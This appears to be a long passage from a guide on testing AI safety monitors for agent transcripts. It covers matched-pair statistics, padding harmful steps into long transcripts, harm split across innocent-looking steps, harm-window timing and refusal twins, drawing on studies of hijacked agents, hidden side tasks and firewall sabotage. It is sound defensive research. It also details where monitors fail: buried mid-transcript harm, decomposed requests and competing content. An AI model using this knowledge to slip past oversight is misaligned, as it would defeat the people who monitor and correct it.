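Suppose a tester builds 120 matched pairs from 120 different bookkeeping tasks. Each transcript has a 10-step version and a padded 200-step version, and the tester has already fixed one threshold on 300 other harmless runs. The monitor gives these verdicts on the 120 harmful transcripts:

| | Flags padded version | Misses padded version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags short version | 78 | 24 | 102 |
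| Misses short version | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 84 | 36 | 120 |

Recall is 102/120 = 85% on the short versions and 84/120 = 70% on the padded ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. The drop comes entirely from the 30 transcripts where the verdict changed. The monitor lost b = 24 of them with padding and gained c = 6. With n = 120, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.15 ± 0.085

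or between 6.5 and 23.5 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two versions as separate samples, the interval would be wider, from 4.6 to 25.4 points. For a single rate, Bhardwaj recommends the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples. It puts recall on the padded versions between 61% and 77%.

A sign test is a quick check on the direction of the effect. If padding made no difference, each of the 30 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about 0.14% of the time.

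The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Suppose the monitor flags 3 of the 120 harmless twins in their short versions and 9 in their padded versions, with seven new false alarms and one that disappears. Eight fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 1 about 7% of the time. In Bhardwaj's framework, a result like this is "inconclusive" rather than a pass or a fail, and the remedy is to test more pairs.

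The tester also runs the monitor a second time on the same short harmful transcripts. If nine verdicts change, five in one direction and four in the other, random variation could account for roughly nine of the 30 changes between the short and padded versions. Such changes tend to cancel out, so they make the 15-point drop less certain but are unlikely to have caused it.

These calculations assume that the 120 tasks are unrelated. If the tester had made ten versions of each of 12 tasks, or placed the harm at three positions in every transcript, results from the same task would tend to be similar and the interval would be too narrow. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, handle related transcripts by resampling whole groups. In the 12-task example, a program would draw 12 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate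 the drop in recall from all their transcripts. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 2,000 such draws.

### How tests go wrong

Padding a transcript can change its mix of tools as well as its length. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect agents that were following instructions planted by an outsider. When they changed only the test transcripts, by hiding the tool names, the network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The AUC of a monitor based on Llama 3.3 70B, which they had not trained on these transcripts, fell less, from 0.856 to 0.765. If padding introduces unfamiliar tools, a tester might attribute this kind of loss to length, so the padding should use the same tools as the rest of the run, in similar proportions.

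The wording can also reveal which transcripts are harmful. In AgentDojo, a public collection of agent runs, Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless run. A rule that searched for those phrases had an AUC of 0.998. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.996 when they trained it on other AgentDojo runs, but only 0.52 when they trained it on a different benchmark, because it had learned the wording of one set of test data. Running a similar classifier on the matched pairs is an easy check, and a score well above 0.5 means that the harmful versions may share a superficial feature.

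Some twins meant to be harmless still contain harmful steps. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 twins by copying a harmful transcript up to a certain point and having the agent refuse to continue. If the refusal comes late, the agent may already have done something harmful, so they count a flag on the earlier harmful steps as correct. If the agent refuses at the first harmful act, its conduct is harmless, but the user's harmful requests remain in the transcript. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these twins. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on whether the monitor is supposed to judge the agent or the user, so the tester has to decide this before labelling the transcripts.

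Padding can also introduce harm by accident. Xu's automatic check caught two filler passages that happened to contain values used in the test. In the bookkeeping case, padding from real runs might include another payment to one of the two firms, which would push the harmless twin over the limit. A short program that totals the payments to each recipient would catch this error.

Choosing the threshold on the test set can make a monitor look better than it is. For their main results, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best score on the test transcripts, subject to a false-positive rate of at most 10%. One monitor's first flag fell inside the harm window in 43% of harmful transcripts, but in only 21% when they set the threshold on a separate tenth of the harmless transcripts. Over 500 random divisions of the harmless transcripts, choosing on the test set raised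 this percentage by about 12 points on average for monitors using the same model, Gemma 4. Average recall hardly changed, because a monitor with a slightly lower threshold still flags the transcript. Its first flag often comes too early to count, though, so the timing measure depends much more on the exact threshold than recall does.

A separate calibration set can also be too small. One such set had only about 58 transcripts, and it gave one monitor a threshold so strict that the monitor flagged just 1.3% of harmless transcripts and caught only 54% of harmful ones. The same monitor caught 86% of harmful transcripts when its threshold was chosen on the test set.

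Test sets usually contain far more harm than real use does. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that included both harmful and harmless cases. This matters for precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are actually harmful. If π is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

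precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. On a test set where half the transcripts are harmful, about 80% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are harmful, 7.6% of its flags are correct, or about 12 false alarms for every correct flag. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless transcripts. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones but 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones, so its precision at a 2% rate of harm could be anywhere from 3.9% to 11.7%.

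The harmless twins in matched pairs are deliberately hard for a monitor to classify. They show whether the monitor responds to the harm itself, but its false-positive rate on them will probably be higher than in daily use. To estimate how many false alarms people would have to review, the tester needs a separate sample of ordinary runs.

### A flawed benchmark that two models approved

Asking a language model to check the test is not enough to catch such errors. For the first version of the benchmark in *The Oversight Gap*, Xu wrote one correct and one leaked value by hand for each of the 40 kinds of personal detail. Xu intended that nobody could tell from a single reply whether its value was the leaked one. Two frontier language models independently reviewed and approved all 40 cases.

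A sign test then showed that the cases were biased. In 25 of the 28 cases where the two values had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven fewer than 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore do better than chance by flagging high values, even without any information about the customer's true value.

Xu rebuilt the benchmark with values assigned by coin toss, and three of the original findings no longer held. One model that had scored 50% balanced accuracy under every procedure now reached 79%. The apparent finding that reasoning made monitors worse reversed. Models that received the customer's true value, but no instruction to compare it with the reply, fell from 90% to 68.2%, because some of their earlier success had come from the size of the values.

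The same test is easy to run on matched pairs. For each feature a program can measure, such as transcript length, number of tool calls or payment size, the tester counts the pairs in which the harmful version has the higher value, leaving out ties. With 20 features, on average one would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the cut-off should be stricter, such as 0.25% (5% divided by 20). If the harmful version were longer in 80 of 120 pairs and shorter in 40, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 0.03%. That is below the cut-off, so the tester would have to rebuild the pairs before running any monitor.

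## Testing a monitor on harmful steps buried in long transcripts

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but benchmarks for monitors rarely include any longer than 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger buried harmful actions in up to 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work and asked three frontier models, acting as monitors, whether the transcript contained anything harmful. All three missed harmful actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones.

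There was reason to expect some decline in monitors' performance on longer transcripts. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) had found that language models get worse, often unevenly, as their input grows, even at simple tasks such as copying a series of repeated words. Monitoring is harder than copying because the monitor has to notice a harmful step that nobody has pointed out to it.

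### The two test sets

For the first test set, Martin and Roger took a clean session of Claude Code and added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell commands. The added command either sent the user's data to an outside address or ran a script from one. These attacks are obvious, and each takes up a single line.

The second set uses transcripts in which the agent deliberately disables a firewall, which is a subtler harm. They come from MonitorBench, a benchmark for agent monitors. Martin and Roger added clean Claude Code sessions to the start of these transcripts, or to both ends. The sessions came from one author's own work, so they are realistic but not very varied.

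Padding the transcript removes no evidence, so it does not lower the best possible score. Any loss of accuracy comes from the monitor failing to use evidence it still has.

### The prompt and the false-positive rate

The monitors were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort. Their prompt resembles the one Anthropic uses to review finished transcripts automatically. It lists types of harm for the monitor to look for in the transcript, such as sabotage, deception and weakened security. After the transcript, the prompt instructs the monitor to be suspicious but balanced and describes legitimate activities it should not flag.

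The model must give a yes-or-no verdict on the first line of its reply, so if it does no reasoning beforehand, the verdict comes before any written analysis.

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the rate precisely, and they could not calculate an AUC because the models gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same model across transcript lengths more than comparisons between models. A model that catches less harm than another may just have a higher threshold for flagging anything.

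Transcript length could also change how readily a monitor flags. If a monitor flagged long transcripts less readily, whether harmful or not, it would miss more harm even if it still separated harmful from harmless transcripts as well as before. The operator could then recover the lost recall by lowering the threshold.

The shift can also go the other way. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that monitors grew more suspicious of harmless runs as transcripts got longer. A tester should therefore run the harmless twins at every length and report both error rates for each length.

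### How many more actions the monitors missed

On the firewall cases, the three models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they read the original transcript alone.

A ratio like this can mislead without the underlying miss rates. A monitor can miss 30 times as many cases only if it missed at most 3.3% to begin with, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. So the highest multiple must belong to a monitor that did very well on short transcripts. A monitor whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% misses 30 times as many cases and loses 29 points of recall. One whose miss rate rises from 40% to 80% misses only twice as many, but it loses 40 points of recall and ends up much worse.

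A small multiple, such as a doubling of the miss rate, is also hard to establish. With 120 matched pairs of transcripts, a rise from 5% to 10% is six more misses. The monitor might miss nine cases in the long version that it caught in the short one, and catch three in the long version that it missed in the short one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Detecting a doubling from a low base takes several hundred pairs.

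At more ordinary lengths, the loss in monitor performance can be small. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, used transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out a hidden task alongside the one they were given. The median length was about 28,000 tokens. A monitor with 31 billion parameters that read whole transcripts had an AUC of 0.937 on the shortest third, 0.912 on the middle third and 0.903 on the longest. The transcripts were not padded, so the longer ones also involve different tasks, which may explain some of the small decline. Martin and Roger's padding alone was nearly 30 times the median length here, and a tester who stopped at 28,000 tokens would have had little warning of their results.

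### Where the harmful step lies

Martin and Roger moved the added command to different places in the transcript while keeping the transcript's length the same. The models had the most trouble finding the command in the middle, and this effect was stronger for a model that did not reason before answering. Because the length was constant, a general tendency to flag long transcripts less often can't explain the difference.

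Padding on both sides of the firewall cases had a larger effect. With 500,000 tokens before the harmful transcript and 100,000 after it, the model without reasoning detected only 5% of the attacks. Flagging transcripts at random, at the highest false-positive rate the researchers allowed, would have detected nearly 2%.

The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, also fell, but by much less. More reasoning usually raised recall in the other tests too, but a larger reasoning budget did not improve GPT-5.4's recall on the firewall cases with padding in front. The budget is only an upper limit, and Opus 4.6 did not use a larger one when it was available, so a tester should record how many reasoning tokens the monitor actually produced.

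Given these results, a test that puts the harm only at the end is a poor guide to how well a monitor reviews finished runs. Such a test is the easiest to build, but the harm in a finished run can be anywhere, and the middle of a long session is much longer than its end.

### Checking repeatedly during the run

If a monitor overlooks harm because so much text follows it, one remedy is to have the monitor judge the transcript before that text is added. Martin and Roger did this by repeatedly running the monitor during each transcript, each time showing it everything up to and including the latest action. They also tried checking after only some of the actions, which requires fewer monitor calls. More frequent checks caught more of the harm.

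In the 202-step bookkeeping run, a single review at the end comes 52 steps after the second payment. With a check every 20 steps, the next check after that payment is at step 160, only ten steps later. But no check can come soon after both payments, because they are 90 steps apart.

Repeated checks also don't shorten the text that comes before the harm. In the test with 800,000 tokens of padding, the monitors missed more than they did without it, even though the harmful transcript was already at the end. An extra check would have given them much the same long text to read. Repeated checks therefore probably recover only part of the lost detection when the harm comes late in a long session.

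Each check also gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, so the tester has to measure the false-positive rate over the whole run. Repeated monitoring takes a lot of compute, because every check rereads the earlier steps.

Checking a run several times can improve recall even if the timing of the checks makes no difference. A monitor with a 30% chance of catching a harmful run on each attempt would catch it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). To test whether timing matters, a tester can compare five checks spread over the run with five verdicts on the finished transcript, at the same false-positive rate per run.

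### Reminders in the transcript

Because the models could recognise the obvious attacks when the transcript ended right after them, Martin and Roger tried a cheaper remedy. After every tool call in the monitor's copy of the transcript, they inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions, so the instruction was always near the step it applied to.

The reminders helped with the single-line attacks, but not with the firewall cases when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. This may be because a reminder makes the monitor look again at each step, which is enough if the step is plainly harmful on its own but does not help it judge a step whose harm depends on what the agent was supposed to be doing.

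More specific reminders might do better. In Xu's experiments on short exchanges, naming the exact thing to check closed most of the gap to the best possible score. A reminder for the bookkeeping monitor could state the $5,000 rule instead of asking about harm in general. Martin and Roger's results don't show whether this would work over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a reminder about one rule could make the monitor more likely to miss other harms. A tester who tries it should include harms that the reminder doesn't mention. They should also put the same reminders in the harmless transcripts, since repeated prompts to look for harm could easily raise the false-positive rate.

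### Fine-tuning

Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older model, on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of training data.

One set consisted of real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks inserted, and used the same prompt as the test. The trained model became much better at finding one-line attacks, which were similar to its training examples. Its improvement on the firewall cases with padding in front was not statistically significant.

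The other set replaced agent transcripts with artificial logs. In one version, the model read a log of company spending and a policy on which employees needed approval for which transactions, and had to find the violations. A program can generate any number of these logs with known answers, so the approach would be attractive if the skill carried over to agent transcripts. The best version slightly improved the model's performance on the one-line attacks but made it worse on the firewall cases. Adding more varied logs did not help.

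Martin and Roger suspect that the first kind of training mainly taught the model to notice shell commands that looked out of place. They still take the gain as evidence that models can do better on long transcripts than they do by default, and that better training data might produce this improvement. The first training set would have looked like a success if the model had been tested only on the one-line attacks, so people judging a fine-tuned monitor have reason to ask for results on a type of harm that was absent from its training data.

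All the harm in the study occurs within a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect that harm spread over a whole run could be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

### How much robustness varies between models

Martin and Roger's three models differed widely in how much they lost. Xu tested seven older models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns and found an even sharper division. Each session contained tool calls and results, and the reply that might reveal another customer's data came in the middle. The monitors saw two runs of the same request that differed only in the other customer's data.

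On average, longer transcripts seemed to reduce accuracy only modestly when the monitors had a rule telling them to compare the two replies. Their balanced accuracy was 90.0% on single exchanges and 86.3% at 16 turns. Without the rule, it fell from 65.8% to 55.9%, and the monitors lost most of their small advantage over guessing. An explicit instruction may therefore matter more in a long transcript than in a short one.

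The average obscures large differences between the models. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns, which left them barely better than chance. The other five models stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points.

Xu found nothing in the short-session scores that predicted which models would collapse. A predictor could still exist, since only two of the seven models collapsed, but a monitor with an excellent score on short transcripts may not keep it on long ones. The experiment was also narrow, with synthetic sessions and almost no room for the models to reason.

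Scores on general tests of long-context ability also fall as inputs get longer. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores decline steadily with each doubling of length. Beyond that, some drop abruptly, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and a few others lose only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. A model that held steady over Xu's 64 turns could therefore still fail at several hundred thousand tokens.

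*ATLAS* places Opus 4.6 in its robust group, yet the model missed at least twice as many harmful actions after Martin and Roger padded the transcripts. These results are compatible because a decline that would be modest on a general benchmark can double a monitor's misses. If recall falls from 90% to 80%, for example, the monitor misses 20% of harmful actions instead of 10%. A good long-context score can help a tester choose which models to try, but it can't replace a test of monitoring at the transcript lengths the operator expects.

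### What the padding contains

Length may not be the main reason monitors miss harmful steps in long transcripts. According to *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), many earlier studies changed the input's length and content together, so they could not separate the two effects. In the paper's experiments on finding information in long inputs, most of the drop in performance as length increased came from competing content, meaning material that could be mistaken for the right answer.

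*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) offers a simple model of such losses. A reader has to approve or deny a request on the basis of a log, and each extra line has some chance of making it lose track of the events that matter. If the log has n₁ lines of one type and n₂ of another, the probability that the reader keeps track is

σ = u + (1 − u) e^(−(ε₁n₁ + ε₂n₂))

Here u is the share of cases that no amount of text disrupts, and each ε measures how disruptive one line of a given type is. Fitting the paper's data required both u and a separate ε for each type of line.

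For example, suppose u is 0.2, and ε is 0.001 for an unrelated line of padding and 0.01 for a line resembling the decisive one. The reader keeps track 49% of the time with 1,000 unrelated lines but only 31% of the time with 200 similar lines, so the shorter log is harder to follow.

The model also assumes that the position of the decisive event makes no difference. Martin and Roger's results contradict this for their monitors, so the model's formula can't be used unchanged to predict how well a monitor will find buried harm.

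Their padding was real coding sessions, which are full of legitimate shell commands, so it probably contained both unrelated and competing material. A tester can measure the effect of each by building two padded versions of the same length. In the bookkeeping case, one version would add steps that read and file invoices, and the other would add legitimate payments to other firms. If recall falls much further with the added payments, a test padded with filing will overstate the monitor's recall on an agent that makes payments all day.

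### When longer runs are easier to monitor

In November 2026, Yong, Arnav and colleagues reported in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that harm was generally easier to detect in longer agent runs, which seems to contradict all of the above. Their agent was a version of Kimi-K2.6 that they had trained to control how it wrote its reasoning. It worked in 17 SHADE-Arena environments, each with an ordinary task and a hidden one.

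The monitor, GPT-5.5, saw the ordinary task and the agent's reasoning, but not the agent's tool calls. The researchers multiplied the monitor's recall by the share of harmless runs it did not flag, so a perfect monitor scores 1. When the agent had no special instructions about its reasoning, the score was close to 1 in the longer runs and lower in the shorter ones.

The two studies lengthen transcripts in different ways. In Martin and Roger's first test set, the harm is one added line and the rest is padding, so the evidence stays the same as the transcript grows. But an agent that needs many steps for a hidden task may write about it repeatedly, which gives the monitor more evidence as the run gets longer.

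Both effects can occur in the same monitor. Suppose an agent mentions its hidden task in half of the steps it takes toward it, and the monitor detects 80% of these mentions. The monitor then catches a one-step task 40% of the time. If the task takes five steps, and the steps are independent, the monitor detects at least one mention 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If padding halves the share of mentions detected to 40%, the monitor catches the one-step task 20% of the time and the five-step task 67% of the time, so the longer task is still easier to catch.

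Selection could also explain part of the pattern. Yong and colleagues calculated recall only from runs in which the agent completed the hidden task. Long runs probably involve harder tasks, and an agent that succeeds at a hard hidden task is more likely to have reasoned about it openly. Long runs in which the agent forgot the hidden task, and so wrote little about it, are excluded. Yong and colleagues are therefore comparing successful runs on different tasks, while Martin and Roger compare the same harm with and without padding.

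The original Kimi-K2.6 scored near the maximum at every length where it had results, but most of its successful runs were long, so its high scores are weak evidence about short runs. Because Yong and colleagues measured length in agent steps rather than tokens, their long runs can't be matched to a particular amount of Martin and Roger's padding.

Leaving transcripts at their natural lengths can make results misleading, even in a test unrelated to reasoning. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) reports that a classifier using only transcript length reached an AUC of 0.940 on R-Judge, a collection of agent transcripts labelled as safe or unsafe. Its AUC fell to chance once the transcripts were matched for length.

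The findings don't conflict so far, but nobody has tested them against each other directly. A tester could take successful runs of different natural lengths, add the same amount of harmless work to each, and score every version with and without the agent's reasoning. The change from padding would show how much burying the harm weakens detection, and the difference between the original runs would show how much extra evidence comes with a longer task. If scores for the longer runs drop sharply without the reasoning, an operator whose logs omit it should expect results closer to Martin and Roger's.

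### Models released since

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of Martin and Roger's tests on newer models. The closest evidence comes from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), in which newer models had to find messages that the experimenters planted in harmful conversations. GPT-6 Astra picked out exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 that it answered, but refused to answer the other 741.

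These models are very good at finding planted evidence when given the whole conversation. But the experiment did not vary the amount of padding, so it can't show how much worse they would do over 800,000 tokens.

Fable 5.1's success rate also depends on how the tester counts refusals. It is 100% if they are left out and 71% if each one counts as a failure. An operator who sends every refused transcript to a second model or a person may miss few harmful steps, but one whose software treats a missing verdict as "not suspicious" would miss them in 29% of these transcripts without any warning. Testers should handle refusals the same way as the system the test represents, and report how many occur at each transcript length.

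## Testing a monitor on harm split across many steps

The harm in Martin and Roger's tests fits in a short stretch of the transcript, so a monitor can recognise it by looking at that stretch. When a harmful operation is split across many steps, there may be no single stretch that reveals it, and the monitor has to combine steps that are unremarkable on their own.

### Why the pieces pass review

A step that looks harmless usually comes from a harmless run, because far more harmless runs than harmful ones contain it. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and every harmful run contains the same three steps: the agent drafts a notice from the IT department, opens a new email account and looks up staff addresses. Suppose each step also occurs in 10% of harmless runs, independently of the others. A monitor that sees one of these steps should put the probability of harm at about 1%. With two steps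 the probability rises to 9%, and with all three it reaches 50%. A monitor that judges each step alone puts the probability at about 1% each time, which is too low to raise an alarm.

To reach 50%, a monitor has to keep a record of the earlier steps and what connects them. In the bookkeeping case, when the second payment arrives 90 steps after the first, the monitor needs the first payment's recipient and amount, along with the $5,000 rule. It can't keep only the suspicious steps, because the first payment didn't look suspicious at the time. A provenance graph can help. The one in *Back to Basics* (2026) links steps to the files, packages and outside resources they involve.

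The calculation also assumes that the three steps occur independently in harmless runs. But a real IT department might take all three whenever it contacts staff, in which case seeing all three is hardly more suspicious than seeing one. A test of split harm therefore needs some harmless transcripts that contain all the steps together and others that contain only one.

Splitting is only one reason that monitors miss harm. *StepGuard* (2026) classifies, by cause, the misses of a guard that inspects each tool call before it runs. Risks spread over several steps account for 17.5% of the misses, slightly less than malicious intent that the guard failed to recognise (19.8%). The 17.5% share would be higher in a test with more split harm.

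### 582 harmful tasks and a simulated agent

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark from DecomposedHarm, an earlier collection that divides harmful goals into sequences of innocent-looking requests, which people then checked. The benchmark has 582 of these sequences and 583 ordinary tasks that also take several requests. Each harmful task has an ordinary counterpart, and the two often open with a similar request. They still differ in more than the harmful part, so a monitor could get some help from subject matter or wording in telling them apart.

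The collection contained only the user's requests. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's messages, its calls to a fixed list of 25 tools, and the results of those calls. No tool ran. A step usually takes three messages, in which the agent announces an action, makes the call and gets the result. Harmful transcripts average 30 messages and harmless ones 28.

The researchers showed Gemma the harmful goal so that it would interpret each request as the user intended, but this sometimes led the simulated agent to pursue the goal before the user had asked for it. To check whether this had made the harm easier to detect, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without showing Gemma the goal. A monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the originals. Showing Gemma the goal is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but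 invented tool results could differ from real ones in other ways that help a monitor.

### One message or the whole conversation

The benchmark compares 17 monitor configurations. The single-message monitor reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it. The intent monitor runs after every message, whoever sent it. It reads the conversation so far and rates how malicious the tasks are taken together. The action monitor runs only after the agent's messages. It also reads the conversation so far, but rates the agent's latest action. An extract-and-evaluate monitor first picks out at least five quotations from the conversation, then scores them alongside the user's first message.

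Nine more configurations use prompts from the DecomposedHarm paper, which show the monitor the user's messages and the tool results but not the agent's replies. Another configuration adapts one of those prompts to judge the agent's actions. The last three use ready-made safety classifiers.

These are the results with Gemma as the monitor, on the plain and interleaved transcripts together, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

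| Monitor | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| Whole conversation, rating intent | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| Whole conversation, rating the latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% |

The intent monitor missed 4.4% of harmful transcripts, about a fifth of the single-message monitor's 21.6%. However, the two monitors also differ in the question they are given and the point in the run at which they are used. The action monitor is a fairer comparison with the single-message monitor because they differ mainly in whether they see the history. Its recall was nearly the same as the intent monitor's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the history. The intent monitor also had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089 on the plain set.

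The single-message recall of 78.4% is less certain than it looks, because 12% of the resampled sets of transcripts had no usable threshold that kept false positives within 10%. Four of the DecomposedHarm prompts had this problem on the actual test set, because they gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts.

Some pieces are harmful on their own, which also helps the single-message monitor. The benchmark requires only that no single request achieves the final goal, so a piece can be plainly harmful, such as logging in to a company's portal with a stolen password.

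The researchers' recall calculation also favours such pieces. They left out 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts because a model that labelled them found no concretely harmful action. In some of these, the simulated agent may have done nothing harmful. In others, the harm may lie only in the combination of actions, and these cases are the most important for testing splitting. A tester using this benchmark should report recall on them separately.

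### Harmless requests in between

In the interleaved set, harmless requests separate some of the harmful ones, and the average transcript grows to 42 messages. AUC changed by at most 0.012 for any of the prompted monitors on Gemma, and recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Combining the pooled results with those for the plain set gives the recall on each set:

| Monitor | Plain set | Interleaved set |
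|---|---|---|
| Single message | 81% | 76% |
| Whole conversation, rating intent | 97% | 94% |
| Whole conversation, rating the latest action | 95% | 93% |

The single-message monitor lost the most, but it never sees the added requests and the harmful ones together, so mixing them can't be the cause. Gemma wrote the interleaved transcripts from scratch, so the harmful messages themselves differ between the two sets. That difference could explain this monitor's loss and also the smaller losses of the monitors that read everything.

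The results are also biased in the other direction, because only the harmful transcripts gained requests. The extra messages gave a monitor more chances to flag those transcripts without raising the measured false-positive rate.

The results suggest that a dozen extra messages make little difference to a monitor that reads everything, but they can't show what happens when hundreds of steps separate the pieces. The transcripts were also fixed before any monitor read them, so recall could be lower against a user who changes tactics after being flagged.

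### The harm window

Recall gives a monitor credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues define the harm window as

W = [E, X]

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. X is the first tool call at or after the message in which the agent commits to the final goal. If no tool call follows that message, X is the message itself. Only the monitor's first flag counts, and it must fall between E and X, inclusive.

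Their worked example has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. At message 14, the agent drafts an email designed to get employees' passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, and at message 51 it logs in to the company's portal as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the company's financial data to an outsider, and at message 68 it makes the call that sends it. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68.

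A first flag at message 14 is early, because the agent has written the email but not yet decided to send it. A first flag at message 25 or message 67 is timely and gets full credit, even though the agent has stolen passwords and entered the portal by message 67. A first flag at message 71 is late, because the data is already gone. A timely flag can therefore come well after the first real damage, as long as it comes before the final goal is complete.

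The start of the window is a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose E for each transcript without seeing the stated goal. A second model labelled 40 of the transcripts and picked the same message in 27. Most disagreements were about whether an action counted as harmful. The median window is ten messages long, so moving its start by a few messages can easily turn an early flag into a timely one.

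### Why high recall goes with poor timing

Of the seven Gemma configurations in the paper's main comparison, each caught 78% to 96% of harmful transcripts, but placed the first flag inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Those are the best timing results at any threshold that kept the false-positive rate within 10%. When the researchers set the threshold on separate harmless transcripts instead, the first flags fell as follows:

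| Monitor | Early | In the window | Late | Never | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Whole conversation, rating intent | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Whole conversation, rating the latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 8% |

Almost all the badly timed flags are early. A threshold low enough to catch nearly every harmful transcript is often low enough to flag the preparation too. Suppose a monitor gives the drafted email a 6, the decision to send it an 8 and the final theft a 10. With a threshold of 6, the first flag falls on the draft, which is early. With a threshold of 7, it falls on the decision to send, which is timely. The monitor catches the transcript either way, so recall doesn't change.

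The intent monitor did poorly partly because it scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flags a harmful request one message before the agent acts on it. The window always starts with an agent message, so that early flag gets no credit. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the intent monitor's best timing result rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

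### Is an early flag an error or a warning?

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) counts a flag before the first harmful step as a false alarm. Its benchmark contains harmful and harmless coding-agent runs, and each harmful run is labeled with the step where the harm begins. A guard with 847 fixed patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those flags came at the labeled step or within three steps after it. Flagging at random moments would have achieved 24%. The guard also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so its early flags were noise.

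In the split-harm benchmark, the intent monitor flagged 89% of harmful transcripts early, but only 8% of harmless ones at any point. The two figures would be much closer if the early flags were random. Something in the opening of the harmful transcripts sets them apart, although it could be the user's wording as well as the agent's conduct.

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or building a profile of a private person. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label came too late. One had no basis. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of baseless flags is wide, from about 1% to 23%.

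Whether a warning about preparation is useful depends on what it triggers. A reviewer alerted at message 14 has time to investigate before anyone receives the email, but a gate that ends the run there would also stop an IT department from drafting a legitimate notice. A monitor can flag harm on time when the harm has a clear starting point. A language-model judge in *StepShield* caught 95% of harmful runs, and 89% of those flags came within the three-step limit. Split harm often has no clear starting point, so a strict window penalises monitors for missing a boundary that even the labellers disagree about.

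A tester can report timing with both the strict window and one that starts a few messages earlier. Starting the window four messages earlier raised five monitors' timing results by 14 to 27 points and did not change their ranking. Matched pairs are a firmer check. If the harmful and harmless versions are identical up to some step, a monitor that raises a flag before that step will do so in both versions, and the flag in the harmless one counts as a false alarm. In the bookkeeping case, a flag on the first payment would fail this check because the harmless version contains the same payment.

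### Why monitors flag refused requests

The benchmark applies this check with refusal twins, which copy the start of a harmful transcript and end with a refusal. Pramod and colleagues made three twins for each of 548 harmful transcripts, placing the refusal at the agent's first harmful act, at its commitment to the final goal, or at a random turn in between.

In the twin transcripts, the agent refused at the point of its first harmful act, so any flag was a false positive. Gemma flagged 28% of the twins when used as the single-message monitor, 47% as the action monitor and 95% as the intent monitor. All the flags from the first two monitors came before the refusal, on the same preparation that produces early flags in the harmful transcripts. In a related comparison of 582 pairs, the action monitor scored the harmful action higher than the refusal in 561 pairs and equally in the other 21,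 but it had usually raised a flag before that step.

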